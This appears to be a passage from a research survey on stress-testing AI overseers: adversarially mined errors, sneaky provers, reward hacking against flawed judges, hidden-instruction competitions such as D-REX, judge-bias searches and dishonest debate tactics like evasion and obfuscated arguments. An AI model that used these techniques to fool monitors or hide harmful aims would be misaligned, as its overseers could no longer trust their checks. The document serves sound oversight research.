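The share of planted errors that an overseer catches depends on how hard people tried to fool it. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured that effort directly in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They built a classifier to filter the output of a model that continues stories. The classifier read three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and blocked the fourth if it introduced an injury to any character. The researchers treated each false acceptance as if it were a catastrophe. Ordinary people can recognise injuries in fiction, which made the gold labels easier to obtain.

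Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but that the classifier scored as safe. The researchers then retrained the classifier on three kinds of attack, adding one kind at a time. The first was passages that contractors had written unaided, the second was GPT-3's paraphrases of those passages, and the third was passages that contractors had rewritten with a tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

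The table gives the average time that contractors needed to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Original classifier | Classifier trained on all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Retraining roughly doubled the time people needed to get an injury past the classifier, with or without the tool. Ziegler and colleagues found no such improvement on a random sample of 100,033 ordinary passages, each labeled by at least two people. Of the 2,447 that contained an injury, the original classifier missed two, and the three retrained versions each missed two or three. All four also blocked about a quarter of the harmless passages, which was tolerable only because the story model could write another passage.

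As in Adversarial NLI, the times depend on who is attacking and on what counts as a success. Contractors tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the better-trained classifiers. One passage that fooled the original classifier made it clear that a character had lost a hand, while the worst of ten sampled passages that fooled the final classifier only implied that someone's father had died. This difference may overstate the progress, because the researchers found more blatant failures when they used the same tool, partly because they searched in different ways. A classifier that takes a contractor 26 minutes to fool may take a more skilled attacker much less time.

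Passages that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier versions nearly as often, so most of its remaining weaknesses were old ones that earlier rounds had missed, not new ones created by retraining. The final classifier caught most of the passages that contractors had used to fool its predecessors, so its score on those would have understated how many failures were left.

Redwood Research later wrote that it originally aimed to build a system that, as far as its researchers could tell, never produced an injury. The project fell well short, since a contractor with the tool could still find a failure in under half an hour.

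### Test sets since 2025

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five public datasets for testing critics, made up of long solutions that experts marked as sound or flawed. Four cover medical questions, graduate-level science, mathematics, and programming. The fifth covers law, surgery, and Lojban, an artificial language, and labels each sentence separately. Because the datasets include sound solutions, they can show when a critic wrongly rejects a solution as well as when it wrongly accepts one.

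A model must determine whether a solution is flawed and identify any error. The table shows the best results on three of the datasets, from models released in 2024 and 2025. The F1 score combines the share of sound solutions that a model accepts with the share of accepted solutions that are sound.

| Dataset | Who made the errors | Best F1 for sound or flawed | Best model named the error | Comparison for naming the error |
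|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Models, unintentionally | 0.94 | 80% | 34%, one clinician |
| Mathematics | Models | 0.87 | 87% | 91%, a model shown the correct solution |
| Graduate-level science | Human experts, deliberately | 0.80 | 69% | 79%, a model shown the correct solution |

On the mathematics and science sets, half the solutions are sound, so a model that accepted everything would get an F1 of 0.67. The 0.80 for science is only 0.13 above that baseline. Errors that experts planted were the hardest of the three to identify, but the subjects also differ, so the table can't show how much of the difficulty came from planting.

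Recchia and colleagues found that recognising a flawed solution and identifying its flaw are separate skills. On the science set, GPT-4o did about as well as Claude Opus 4 at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but was worse at naming the error. In the hardest test, arguments about computer programs reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. The best model explained what was wrong 40% of the time, compared with a human baseline of 26%, though low agreement among the experts suggests that some cases are ambiguous. Scoring only the verdict would hide these failures, because an overseer that rejects a flawed proof over an imaginary mistake would be marked correct even though it may accept the next flawed proof.

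Participants in a 2025 competition planted harmful instructions instead of errors. Krishna, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *D-REX*, asked them to write hidden instructions that would lead a model to pursue a harmful aim in its private reasoning while giving the user an answer that looked harmless. In one scenario, an assistant for learning history had to encourage conspiracy theories without appearing to. The competition ran for a few weeks, involved seven models and produced 8,162 samples, each with the model's reasoning as well as its answer.

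Such samples could show whether an overseer notices harmful plans, and whether it needs to see the reasoning to do so. But the main results measure how easily models adopt the instructions, so they don't give an error rate for any overseer. The verdicts came from four judge models, two of which were among the seven models tested, and only the lowest of the four scores counted. A participant's hidden instruction shows what the model was told to do, but someone still has to judge whether the model followed it.

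The results show that a score can depend heavily on which model the attackers targeted. When Krishna and colleagues tested Amazon's Nova Pro on instructions that participants had written while attacking that model, 28% succeeded. On a random sample of 500 from the whole competition, 0.2% did. About 40% succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in both tests. If overseers vary in the same way, one that scores well on cases mined against other overseers may still be vulnerable to an attacker who targets it directly. The researchers, several of them from Amazon, keep the samples private and run submitted models on the samples themselves, so that developers can't train on them.

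Apollo Research's attacks on the Claude Code judge are a recent use of planting on a deployed overseer.

### Whether planted errors resemble a capable AI's

A planted error reflects one person's idea of what an overseer will miss. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted bugs differ considerably from ChatGPT's natural ones. They used short pieces of code and did not investigate bugs spread across many lines, which can be hard to locate or explain. A capable AI could make such errors by accident. An AI trying to deceive an overseer might also choose errors that no contractor would think of. Recchia and colleagues give a similar warning about their own datasets.

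Unlike CriticGPT, OpenAI's newer code reviewer can explore a whole code repository and run programs. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. Trębacz and colleagues tested it on problems in OpenAI's own code that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. This avoids artificial bugs, but the resulting test set is nearly the opposite of a mined one because it consists of the earlier reviewer's successes. If both reviewers overlook the same kind of bug, the test won't contain it. Trębacz and colleagues note that the test also can't show whether the reviewer is right when it reports a new problem.

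The reviewer found a larger share of the known problems in code written by people than in code written by Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Its performance on Codex's code also fell faster when it had less computing time. Codex and the reviewer use the same underlying model, so they may miss the same kinds of problems, although the problems in Codex's code may also have been harder. The difference was modest in everyday use, where authors changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written changes and 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex.

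Another experiment in the CriticGPT study provides the most direct evidence that planted bugs can give too favourable a picture. McAleese and colleagues had ChatGPT attempt difficult competition problems many times, and used automatic tests to find pairs of solutions in which one passed and one failed. Contractors then had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running the code. Nobody had to plant errors, because the model made its own and the test results served as gold labels. Comments from an AI critic did not significantly help the contractors. The researchers suspect this was because the critic, an early version, got one attempt per solution, while they had sampled many solutions to find each pair. They suggest training models to insert the bugs, which should produce errors closer to the ones a model would make.

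## Models that search for wrong outputs an overseer accepts

A model can do the contractor's job of finding errors that an overseer misses. An attacker model proposes an output, the target overseer scores it, and a separate check hidden from the overseer determines whether the output is wrong. If the overseer approved a wrong output, the tester adds it to the mined set. The attacker then tries again, often using the overseer's scores as a guide.

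The separate check is the hard part. A computer can run the loop thousands of times without human help when the task is a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program with hidden tests. Testers usually rely on another model to check responses in a counselling session or to a request for dangerous information, and that model's mistakes enter the test set.

### Prompting, sampling and training

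The simplest attacker is a model told to defend something false. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answer to a graduate-level science question and having it pick a plausible wrong answer, then argue for it for up to 12 rounds. The verifier, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that its defence should stay convincing, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%), though the difference could be due to chance. Both rates come from fixed strategies, so an attacker that adapts could succeed more often.

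An attacker can also generate many outputs and use the overseer's scores to select among them. If the attacker generates enough outputs, even an overseer that wrongly accepts only one in 1,000 will more likely than not approve a wrong one. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) ran an ordinary search of this kind on four small programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round for 12 rounds, and the two highest-scoring programs from each round seeded the next. Half of each program's score came from tests visible to the search, and half came from a Claude Opus 4.8 judge set up as its software's documentation recommends. Hidden tests measured whether the programs were correct.

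The generator was not told to deceive the judge, but on a task of merging overlapping intervals, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored highly and failed the hidden tests. The winning program merged intervals that don't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge found the line responsible, described what it did, and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. Two of the other tasks produced no such programs because the generator solved them from the first round.

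Reinforcement learning trains the attacker itself, with the overseer's approval as the reward. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used a closely related method, training a small Qwen model to prefer answers to grade-school mathematics problems that its judge accepted over answers that it rejected. The model also served as the judge. Zhou made it answer without written reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. During training, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the approval rate did not inflate.

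The gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When the model could reason in writing and got 84% of problems right, the gap was only about nine percentage points. A weak model therefore produces false acceptances quickly, but testers mostly want to know which of a strong model's errors an overseer would accept, and those take much longer to collect.

### The prover-verifier game

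OpenAI used the loop both to attack an overseer and to train it. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a small verifier scored solutions to grade-school math problems written by a larger model, the prover. In its "helpful" role, the prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in its "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones.

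In the version that worked best, the prover's reward depended on v, the verifier's score for its solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. If v was positive, the reward was v when the solution matched the prover's role and −v when it didn't. If v was zero or negative, the reward was −1 either way. The sneaky prover therefore gained nothing from an obvious mistake, and lost the most when it convinced the verifier of a correct answer.

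This scheme needs problems with known answers, both to tell the sneaky prover's successes from the helpful prover's and to give the verifier gold labels to learn from. Kirchner and colleagues checked only the final answer, so a right answer reached by faulty reasoning still counted as correct.

In each round, they trained the verifier on an equal mix of correct and wrong solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, then trained the prover against that verifier. They reset both models to their starting weights before the next round, so the verifier could become more robust only through the new solutions in its training data.

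To measure robustness, the researchers trained separate attackers against each verifier and counted the training steps before an attack succeeded. Two of the three attacks counted as successful when 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Attacks took more steps in later rounds and against larger verifiers. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's training compute remained exploitable until round 4. After the initial round, none of the three attacks succeeded within the 8,000-step limit against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's training compute. Like the minutes a contractor needs to find a failure, these counts apply only to the attackers tested.

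A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they can't rule out badly chosen training settings. If they are right, using copies of one model as both worker and overseer makes the overseer easier to fool.

When the researchers' reward gave more weight to whether a solution suited its role than to whether it was convincing, attacks became easier between rounds 1 and 3. They think the two roles drifted into different writing styles, so the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of the error. A mined set can have the same defect if all its wrong outputs come from one attacker and all its correct outputs come from another source.

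The sneaky prover's solutions became subtler. Early ones often contained several blatant mistakes, while later ones tended to hide a single flaw in otherwise sound work. In a pilot study, contractors who had 45 seconds per solution also judged the later ones less accurately, but Kirchner and colleagues describe the study as potentially flawed.

The game made the helpful prover less accurate than a model trained only to get answers right, a drop known as the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided this drop by splitting the prover's job in two. They first trained a solver for accuracy and froze it, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. The faithful translator had to keep the solver's answer, and lost reward for making that answer convincing when it was wrong. The sneaky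 translator had to argue for a wrong answer, and Kim and Lee gave it the correct answer so that it could avoid arguing for that one.

The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the original game. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. Kim and Lee ran two rounds with small, older models and did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

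### Rewarding a model for exploiting known flaws

A model trained for approval finds an overseer's weaknesses only when they happen to raise its reward. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes an experiment that rewards the model directly for finding them. The experiment uses a simplified form of Codenames, a party game in which one player gives a clue to lead a partner to the good words on a board and away from the bad ones. A fixed program guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops at the first bad word. The true score is the number of good words the program guesses.

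The overseer predicted that score. Because the overseer was a short computer function, the experimenters could give it precise flaws. A "lazy" overseer ignored two of the six good words, a "negligent" one ignored two of the four bad words, and a "biased" one gave two of the bad words half their proper weight. The experimenters trained a Llama 2 model to give clues that the overseer scored highly. In some runs they added a bonus for clues that the flawed overseer rated higher than a flawless one did.

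| Overseer | True score, no bonus | Overseer's score, no bonus | True score, with bonus | Overseer's score, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Lazy | 3.06 | 2.40 | 2.71 | 2.30 |
| Negligent | 2.78 | 4.22 | 1.73 | 4.00 |
| Biased | 2.69 | 4.26 | 1.46 | 3.94 |

With the bonus, the true score under the negligent overseer fell by more than a third, but the score the overseer gave barely changed. A test without the bonus would have badly understated how poor an output this overseer could approve.

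The experimenters then trained a second model, a critic, to point out bad words that the overseer might have missed. This fixed the negligence, and the true score stayed close to 2.9 with or without the bonus. It did not fix the bias, because the biased overseer misjudged those words even when the critic pointed them out.

A best-of-N search found worse clues than the trained model did. Against the negligent overseer with the bonus, the search's clues had a true score of 1.12 and an overseer score of 3.83. The experimenters suspect the search exploited noise in the guessing program. So reinforcement learning isn't always the stronger attack, and testers have reason to try both methods. The bonus requires a flawless overseer for comparison, which was easy to write for a word game but doesn't exist for most real work.

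### Searches aimed at judges and reward models

Automated searches have also produced test sets for general-purpose judges. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou et al., 2026) started with seven known biases, such as a preference for longer answers. A large model rewrote the worse answer in a pair to appeal to one of these biases while trying to leave its errors in place. When the judge chose the worse answer, the large model checked the judge's explanation for biases not yet on the list. One was a tendency to overvalue unusual information. *BiasScope* kept a new bias if it raised the judge's error rate on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with an objectively correct choice.

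Lai and colleagues found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small judges, and these raised the judges' error rates on JudgeBench by 6.9 percentage points on average. That figure is probably somewhat too high, since they kept any bias that raised the error rate at all and measured its effect on the same pairs they used to select it. They then used the method to build a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro, and checked its items with strong models and by hand. Four of the five leading models they tested on it did no better than guessing.

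For *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), researchers searched for patterns of response that earn marks from a rubric-based judge without giving the true answer, then wrote test responses that followed them. Each test response lacks the true answer by design, so the researchers did not need a second judge to check whether it deserved the marks.

Researchers often use the failures to repair the overseer. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) attacked a small chat model together with the reward model used to train it. The attacker wrote a harmful request disguised as a legitimate one, along with a harmful reply and a safe reply. The chat model failed if it answered harmfully, and the reward model failed if it scored harmful text highly. The worst cases were those in which both failed, since nothing in training would then discourage the behaviour. The search produced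 4,000 cases in nine hours on eight graphics processors.

Liang and colleagues retrained the reward model on its failures and on ordinary data, then retrained the chat model with the repaired reward model. The share of attempts that exposed a failure somewhere in the system fell from 63.5% before the repair to 4.3% in a second search. The 4.3% is the success rate of one kind of attacker, which builds its requests from a fixed set of topics, personas, goals and tactics. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss attacks outside that set, such as long conversations.

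Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) got a more discouraging result from a less restricted search in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a model on a reward model's scores for two tasks, counselling patients and writing stories. Every five training steps, a separate "proposer" model read 32 responses with their scores and described each habit that the reward model seemed to be encouraging. A judge then deducted points from later responses that showed one of these habits, and each penalty lapsed once the habit disappeared.

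In counselling, the proposer found 20 such habits, including starting replies with "Okay" and asking several questions at once. Without penalties, the model's score on an outside counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, even though the reward model's score kept rising. With penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80.

Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the reward model itself by adding about 15,000 pairs that illustrated the habits to its 30,000 original examples. Its accuracy on an ordinary test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. In a new training run, the model exploited the repaired reward model too, mostly through new habits. The difference from ARES may come partly from the tasks, but their second attacker was also free to find new kinds of weakness. A low failure rate after a repair is more convincing if the attacker could change its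 approach.

### When another model confirms the errors

A model that confirms errors can label an acceptable output as wrong, and the test set then penalises overseers that correctly accept it. The model can also accept a wrong output that fooled the target, and the tester then discards a real failure, as could happen with VAULT's filter.

ARES shows how much the first kind can matter when real failures are rare. Three security researchers reviewed 100 of its cases and agreed with all of the confirming judge's "safe" labels and 96% of its "unsafe" labels. If the judge labelled about 63 in every 100 replies unsafe in the first search, and 4% of those labels were wrong, it mislabelled about 2.5 of roughly 39 safe replies, or 6%. At that rate, it would report failures in about 6% of replies from a perfectly safe system, more than the 4.3% that the second search found. The comparison is rough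 because the search also counted cases where only the reward model failed. Still, many of the remaining failures, which Liang and colleagues describe as often ambiguous, could be the judge's own mistakes.

A common safeguard is to require several models to agree. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test set for reward models, used two language models to check the accuracy of some responses independently and kept a label only when both agreed. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) used three judges from different model families and a fourth model to settle disagreements. Its attacker targeted a small chat model rather than an overseer, and the judges compared the chat model's replies with a written standard. The attacker produced a confirmed failure on all 45 tasks.

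Pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of verdicts, but nearly all the verdicts were "fail", so they would often agree by chance. If one judge fails 97% of replies and another fails 90%, they will agree by chance about 88% of the time (0.97 × 0.90 + 0.03 × 0.10). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was slightly below zero for every pair. All three judges agreed on every reasoning task but split on a third of the instruction-following tasks, where the standard leaves more room for interpretation.

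Agreement among judges also does little to expose errors that fool all of them. Zhou showed the trained model's wrong answers to a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. In one run, 55% of these answers fooled all three models, and the average over three runs was 65%. A tester who used this panel to confirm errors would have missed more than half of the wrong answers, even if one judge's objection was enough to count an answer as wrong. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) similarly acknowledges that its search, which relies on several reward models, can miss a poor response that all of them overrate.

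It is better to have the confirming model solve the problem before it uses the proposed answer. Zhou's judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when it worked through the problem with the proposed answer in view, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. Zhou explains that the judge then approves a wrong answer only if it independently makes the same mistake.

Gozel found that this works only where the judge can solve the task. On the interval task, the judge no longer approved any wrong programs. On a task about reading durations from text, the judge's own solution was wrong, and the number of wrong programs it approved rose from 37 and 41 in the two original runs to 50 and 75. Price was a poor guide to which judge would do better. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the interval task in one of three attempts, while the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it every time and, under the original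 set-up, approved only four wrong programs out of 96. Testing a judge on the problems in advance cost only a few pence.

### Attackers that repeat themselves

An automated attacker that finds a successful trick tends to keep using it. When Baldo and colleagues trained without penalties, almost every story by the end of training contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for, and about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay". A tester who saved every high-scoring response would have collected thousands of examples of the same few weaknesses.

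Such a set contains less information than its size suggests. Under the correction Kaur uses for families of similar items, 1,000 cases in families of 50, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, carry as much information as about 39 independent cases. A developer could also raise an overseer's score on the set substantially by getting the overseer to catch one trick.

Researchers have several ways to keep a search varied. ARES chooses its topics and tactics at random, favouring those that have worked, but caps the weight of any single one. When one succeeds, ARES also raises the weight of its whole category, so that the attacker tries related ideas. A stronger preference for past successes increased the risk that the search would narrow to a few of them. Lai and colleagues had their large model merge overlapping biases, and Baldo and colleagues discarded any new penalty that an existing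 one already covered. Both checks depend on a model recognising that two cases exploit the same weakness, which is harder when the wording differs.

Varied attacks may succeed less often, so a tester who chooses an attacker only by how often it fools the overseer will tend to favour a repetitive one. But an attacker that spreads its attempts too evenly wastes many of them. In ARES, a chat model repaired with data from the adaptive search gave safe replies to 97% of the requests in one safety test, compared with 91% when the data came from a search that tried every option equally often.

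### Why a set of false acceptances needs acceptable outputs too

An overseer that rejects everything gets a perfect score on a mined set that contains only wrong outputs. The same is true of the CriticGPT test sets, in which every program had a bug. Developers who tune on such a set push their overseer towards rejection, and their scores won't show the problem. When Liang and colleagues left out the data meant to prevent excessive refusals, their repaired chat model did slightly better on one test of harmful requests, but it refused 19% of harmless requests instead of 10%.

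In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error. They gave 19 models the instructions for 222 tasks, such as changing a customer's order or fixing a bug, and had each model write a program to check whether an attempt was acceptable. They ran these programs on 4,993 hidden attempts. Of these, 1,566 were acceptable, including many that solved the task in an unusual way. The other 3,427 were unacceptable, including 798 deliberate attacks on the checking.

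The main score is the percentage of acceptable attempts that a program accepts, plus the percentage of unacceptable ones that it rejects, minus 100. A program that gives every attempt the same verdict scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. GPT-6 Astra came first with 62.1, and the lowest score was 10.6. Every model was better at rejecting unacceptable attempts (79% to 96% rejected) than at accepting acceptable ones (21% to 70% accepted).

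Testing with attacks alone would have missed how often the programs rejected acceptable work. On tasks that involved changing records or other stored data, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs let through none of the attacks but accepted only 23% of the acceptable attempts. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88% to 96% of each model's false rejections came from programs that rejected every attempt at a task. One such program rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted banking tools omitted a harmless look-up. The model had tested the program before submitting it, but never on a solution that used the look-up.

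Yin and colleagues also had to check their gold labels. They dropped 45 of the original 267 tasks because the official checkers were faulty. In 35 of those 45, the checker counted skipped tests as passes. For each task they kept, they confirmed that the test cases would expose a program that always accepted, one that always rejected, and one that accepted only the standard solution.

Adding ordinary acceptable outputs to a test set penalizes an overseer that rejects everything, but it may not reveal the rarer good outputs that an overseer wrongly rejects. Testers can search for these too. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) used a reward model's scores to steer one language model towards good responses that the reward model scored low, and another towards bad responses that it scored high. Two stronger models checked that the responses were still good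 or bad as intended. Random edits and generic prompts, which ignored the reward model's scores, could produce overrated bad responses but failed to produce underrated good ones. Finding false rejections may therefore depend more on searching against the specific overseer than finding false acceptances does.

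## Debaters who search for convincing false answers

Most of the attackers in the last section submitted an output and waited for a verdict. In a debate, the attacker also argues for the output, replies to objections and criticises the alternative, so it can search for persuasive arguments as well as wrong answers that look right.

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having AI systems debate questions that the judge could not answer alone. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Each debater has an incentive to expose the other's false claims, and the judge only has to settle the points they still disagree on.

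Debates also produce labelled test cases. When researchers know which debater is defending the wrong answer, they can count each win for that debater as a false acceptance without checking the verdict. They can then show the transcript to other judges. However, the label is only as reliable as the reference answer, and a wrong verdict may be partly the honest debater's fault.

### Assigned and chosen falsehoods

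A debater who may choose which false answer to defend can look for the one the judge is most likely to believe, while a debater who is assigned a false answer can search only for arguments. Suppose a question has 20 possible wrong answers, and the judge would accept one of them 60% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Debaters who pick a wrong answer at random will fool the judge in about 8% of debates, while debaters who pick the most convincing one will do so in 60%.

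Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model debate as a game in which both debaters simultaneously choose an answer and then argue for it. They propose measuring a set of debate rules by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. In the simplest version, the debaters take turns revealing facts to a judge who will hear only a limited number. If one debater has enough turns to reveal every fact the right answer depends on, an honest debater is guaranteed to win, but this guarantee no longer holds with fewer turns.

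A debater that can choose which answer to defend may choose the true one. The inventors of debate wanted this, but it doesn't help a tester who is collecting errors. Kenton and colleagues told a model to give wrong final answers to mathematics problems, but still rewarded it for convincing the judge. At first it made deliberate mistakes, and sometimes mentioned the instruction in its solution. Later in training it ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly, probably because this was an easier way to win. To keep a model searching for false answers, a tester has to reward it only when its answer is wrong, as OpenAI did with its sneaky provers.

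### OpenAI's physics debates

*Writeup* describes experiments that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people as both the debaters and the judge. The team wanted rules under which a non-expert could reliably tell which of two experts was right. If no such rules existed for people, they expected that it would be difficult to use non-experts' verdicts to train AI systems that have expert knowledge.

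At first, the debaters exchanged short statements and crowdworkers read the transcripts. The crowdworkers rushed, so the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not decide reliably. To show a clear advantage for honesty, the team then aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most 10 minutes with the debate. The team does not report reaching this target.

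The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require understanding but little mathematics. In one, the reader must decide whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Suitable puzzles were hard to find because judges had to get them wrong often, debaters had to be sure of the answer, and no simple argument could settle the matter at once. The team dropped a question about slinkies because videos showed what happened but nobody could explain why. The team noticed only while preparing the dishonest arguments that several other questions had a reasonable case for a different answer. Searching for convincing false answers can therefore also expose bad gold labels.

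The OpenAI team tested and revised its debate rules in a loop. If the judges did well, the next step was to try harder to find ways to defeat the rules, with more debates, harder questions, outside attackers or a cash reward. If the dishonest side won, the team worked out how, described the failure precisely, designed a new rule to prevent it and ran more debates. Adversarial NLI used a similar loop but retrained the model between rounds, while the OpenAI team kept using human judges and changed the rules.

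### How dishonest debaters won

*Debate update*, a December 2020 follow-up by Barnes and Christiano, lists the problems the team had found and the rules it had added. The table shows the main dishonest strategies.

| Strategy | What the dishonest debater does | Rule added |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Ignores a question, pretends not to understand it or changes the subject | Structured rounds that narrow the debate to one disputed claim |
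| Misleading implication | Makes claims that are each true but together suggest a false answer | A question in every round about which answer the claims support |
| Ambiguity | Changes the meaning of a phrase to suit whichever step is under attack | Cross-examination |
| Looping | Raises the same question repeatedly so that the debate never ends | A small cost for choosing where the debate goes next |
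| Overstated confidence | Puts the probability of a claim at 99.99% when the honest figure is 98% | Scores based on the accuracy of stated probabilities, not on wins |
| Obfuscated argument | Builds a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can find | None |

Evasion worked well in free-form debates. In one, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added an unrelated question. Judges found it hard to keep track of which questions were still unanswered.

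Under the structured rules, each debater made an argument of two to four claims in no more than 250 characters. Each then objected to the other's argument, and one disputed objection became the subject of the next round. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose that objection. The judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute.

The narrower rounds made ambiguity more of a problem. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice plus the air. The remaining ice does displace more water, but the total displacement stays the same. The dishonest debater used the term to mean the ice alone when the honest debater disputed the increase, and the ice plus the air when the honest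 debater disputed the spill. The honest debater rarely had enough room to explain this switch to the judge.

Cross-examination makes a debater settle on one meaning for a phrase. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the debater at that point. The opponent can later ask the copy what a phrase meant, and the copy has to answer without knowing which step the opponent plans to attack. If its answers are consistent, the opponent attacks the step that this meaning makes false. If its answers conflict, the opponent shows them to the judge. For human debaters, Barnes and colleagues suggested that a teammate answer instead, having seen only the earlier part of the debate.

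The quality of the judges mattered too. Barnes and Christiano later accepted only people who got all five questions right on a critical reasoning test but at least one wrong on an easy physics quiz. This excluded both careless judges and people who could solve the puzzles themselves.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The rules for structured debate rely on the honest debater knowing which step of a false argument to attack. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose conclusion both debaters know is wrong, even though neither knows where the mistake is.

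They illustrate the problem using RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. A computer can quickly show that it has factors other than 1 and itself, but finding them is extremely hard. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether it has such factors. The honest debater presents a test result and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no such factors below X and none above it.

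At least one of these two claims must be false. But the honest debater can't tell which without knowing something about where the factors lie, and the dishonest debater has chosen X so that the two claims look equally doubtful. The dishonest debater can then split each range in two and do the same again. After 20 rounds there are about a million claims, at most two of which are false. If the judge checks a few at random, they will almost certainly all be true.

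The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test is reliable, so the judge hears similar accusations about two long arguments.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat a debate, because the honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than finding the factors. The physics puzzles worried them more. As far as they could tell, they could build such an argument for every puzzle they had studied, and nothing obvious would distinguish it from an honest one.

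They describe a general method for defending a false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then claims that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these two claims is false (the second if A is true, the first if A is false), but neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater can support each claim with two more built in the same way. The chance that any particular claim is the false one halves at each level, so after ten levels it is about 1 in 1,000.

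Barnes came across a real example while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, seemed to show that water squirts further from one pipe. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the flaw.

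Judges can't reject every long, fragile argument, because honest ones can be long and fragile too. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of the puzzles, each argument had about 30 claims before it was half finished. An expert may also be right for reasons that come from experience and are hard to break into steps a layperson can check.

Obfuscated arguments make awkward test cases. The gold label is clear because testers know that the conclusion is wrong, but they don't know where the error is. They can therefore score only the overseer's verdict, and an overseer could get it right by distrusting every long argument. With a planted bug, testers also know where the error is and can check whether a critic found it.

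### Theoretical replies

The original proof in favour of debate assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so the honest one could always find the flaw in the other's argument. Later proofs drop this assumption but restrict the kinds of question the debaters can argue about.

In "doubly-efficient" debate, one debater writes out a computation step by step, and the other can stop it and dispute a single step. The judge then checks only that step. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a version for uncertain human judgements. It requires that a small error in the judgements change the probability of the final answer by at most K times the size of the error. Even when K is 1, the protocol's constants are so large that the judge must draw millions of samples to settle one dispute. The debaters also have to work through the whole computation,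 which takes too long if each claim depends on many others.

"Prover-estimator" debate (2025) avoids that drawback for questions that break down into stable sets of smaller questions, where a few small errors don't overturn the answer. Its guarantee holds on average over many questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for each question in the same class.

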